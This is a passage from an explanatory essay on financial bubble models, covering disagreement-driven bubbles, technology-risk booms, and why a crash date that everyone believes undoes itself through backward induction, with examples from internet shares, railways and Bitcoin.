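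Unlike Blanchard and Watson's bubble, which has to grow quickly to make up for the risk of a crash, this one doesn't have to grow at all. Instead, a known risk of a crash makes it smaller from the start. If investors think there is a 3% chance each month that the disagreement will end, a resale profit of 20 a year from now is worth about 13 today, compared with 19 without that risk. A share could therefore be badly overpriced for years with no acceleration to measure. And if the chance of the disagreement ending is constant, the date of the crash is again unpredictable.

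The model exaggerates by assuming that short selling is impossible, but Scheinkman and Xiong argue that short selling only has to be limited enough for owners to expect a profit from reselling. That condition fits internet shares in 1999, which were often hard to borrow, and Bitcoin before 2017. The argument is less convincing for Nvidia or Tesla, since pessimists did bet against both.

This model comes closer than the others to giving a date, because people sometimes know in advance when pessimists will be able to sell. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) adds lock-ups to it. Investors know when insiders will be free to sell, but they have to guess how much the insiders will sell. When there are more shares, more optimists have to hold them, which makes the chance to resell less valuable. A forecaster could use this to predict a period of heavy selling,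 though Schultz's evidence on the internet crash is a reason to be cautious about even that.

### A fair bet on a new technology

In all the models so far, the price is too high. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) shows that a boom and crash can happen even when investors price stocks correctly.

In this model, nobody knows how productive a new technology is. Companies try it on a small scale and investors learn from the results. At this stage a failure would hurt the companies involved but not the whole economy, so investors can spread the risk and don't demand much extra return for it. Good results raise expected profits and share prices, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Its failures would then hurt everyone at once, and investors can't spread that risk, so they demand a higher return, which lowers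 the price they will pay.

An example shows how this can produce a crash. Suppose investors expect a company to pay out 100 in ten years, and they want a return of 5% a year. The company is worth 61. Good news doubles the expected payout to 200, and the value rises to 123. If investors then start to want 10% a year, the value drops to 77, a fall of 37%, although nobody has become less hopeful about the technology.

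Investors in this model never expect prices to fall. Pástor and Veronesi call the pattern "observable ex post but unpredictable ex ante". It looks predictable in hindsight because historians study the technologies that succeeded. People who bought railway shares in the 1840s didn't know that railways would succeed.

Pástor and Veronesi tested the idea on American railways before the Civil War and on internet shares. Railway shares fell more than others before and during 1857, about when the country had clearly committed to railways. By then they had also become much more sensitive to movements in the whole market. The Nasdaq's sensitivity to the market doubled between 1997 and 2002, and its volatility tripled. Both peaked in 2002, when prices reached their low. These results agree with the model, but much of this would probably also happen if an ordinary bubble burst, since crashes make share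 prices more volatile.

The size of the internet crash is harder to explain. In the example, the return that investors want would have to jump from 5% to about 22% a year to cause a fall of 78%, like the Nasdaq's. The jump could be smaller if the payout were further away, and some of the fall surely came from disappointing profits. Even so, that is a large increase for a change in risk to explain. The model also doesn't easily explain prices that contradict each other. Scheinkman and Xiong mention the case of 3Com, whose stake in its subsidiary Palm had a higher market value than 3Com itself. Doubt about a technology can't explain that difference unless the rest of 3Com was worth less than nothing.

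Still, the argument weakens direction calls, which otherwise look safe. A critic who calls a bubble whenever a new technology becomes expensive assumes that the price is a mistake. If the price is a fair bet, it will rise on average after the call, and a later crash doesn't show that the critic was right when making it. Cornell makes a similar point about a single company by comparing Tesla with the Mexican peso.

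### Why a believed date fails

Suppose a share costs 300 and everyone is certain it will drop to 100 on 1 June. Nobody would pay 300 for it on 31 May, so the price would drop that day instead. Knowing this, owners would try to sell on 30 May, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the price would drop immediately. Economists call this backward induction. A forecast of a future crash can't be public, fully believed and right about the date, because the belief makes the crash happen sooner.

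Partial belief has a similar but weaker effect. If everyone thinks there is a 50% chance of the drop to 100 and a 50% chance that the price stays at 300, the share will already have fallen to about 200 just before 1 June. On the day, it will either fall to 100 or go back up to 300.

Unlike a dated forecast, an undated one can become common opinion and still be right. Everybody can believe that a price will fall some day and still hold the asset, because there is no last safe day to reason backwards from.

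Forecasting a window instead of a day helps only if the window has no firm end. Suppose everyone believes a bubble will burst within twelve months and that every month is equally likely. The formula from Blanchard and Watson's model, with r still at 0.5%, gives the growth needed to keep people invested.

| Month | Hazard rate if it has not burst yet | Growth needed that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 10% |
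| 7 | 16.7% | 21% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 51% |
| 11 | 50% | 101% |
| 12 | 100% | No growth is enough |

The bubble part would have to grow almost thirteenfold in the first eleven months. Nobody would hold it in the twelfth month, so it would burst by the eleventh. By the same reasoning, it would then have to burst by the tenth, and so on. Sornette's group avoids this problem by allowing some chance that a bubble reaches its critical time without crashing.

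In the timing game, a professional who has just noticed the bubble knows that the crash is at most 16.7 months away, but each professional's window ends on a different day, so they have no common date to work back from. An outsider who didn't know how quickly the professionals were noticing the bubble couldn't calculate any of these windows. Lock-ups and the start of futures trading give a public window, which can persist because nobody knows how much pessimists will sell. A hazard rate that changes with a bubble's age or size would also give a window, if anyone could measure how it changes. A constant hazard rate gives no window, and neither does a fair bet on a new technology, since investors can't foresee the news that will lower the price. Forecasters can use the costs of short selling to estimate when the sceptics will run out of money, but not when the bubble will burst.

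In practice, most forecasts of a date don't set off the early selling that would make them wrong, because few people believe them. The halving rule was public and correctly dated Bitcoin's 2025 peak, but firms such as Bernstein and Grayscale still doubted the four-year cycle two months later, so many large investors evidently hadn't sold on schedule. Keeping a forecast secret also stops traders from acting on it, which is an unintended advantage of the sealed files that Sornette's group used.

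A publicly known method that kept working would gradually lose both protections. The next halving is due around April 2028, and the rule puts the peak after it in September or October 2029. If the success of 2025 has convinced enough holders, they will try to sell in the summer of 2029, and the peak will come early.
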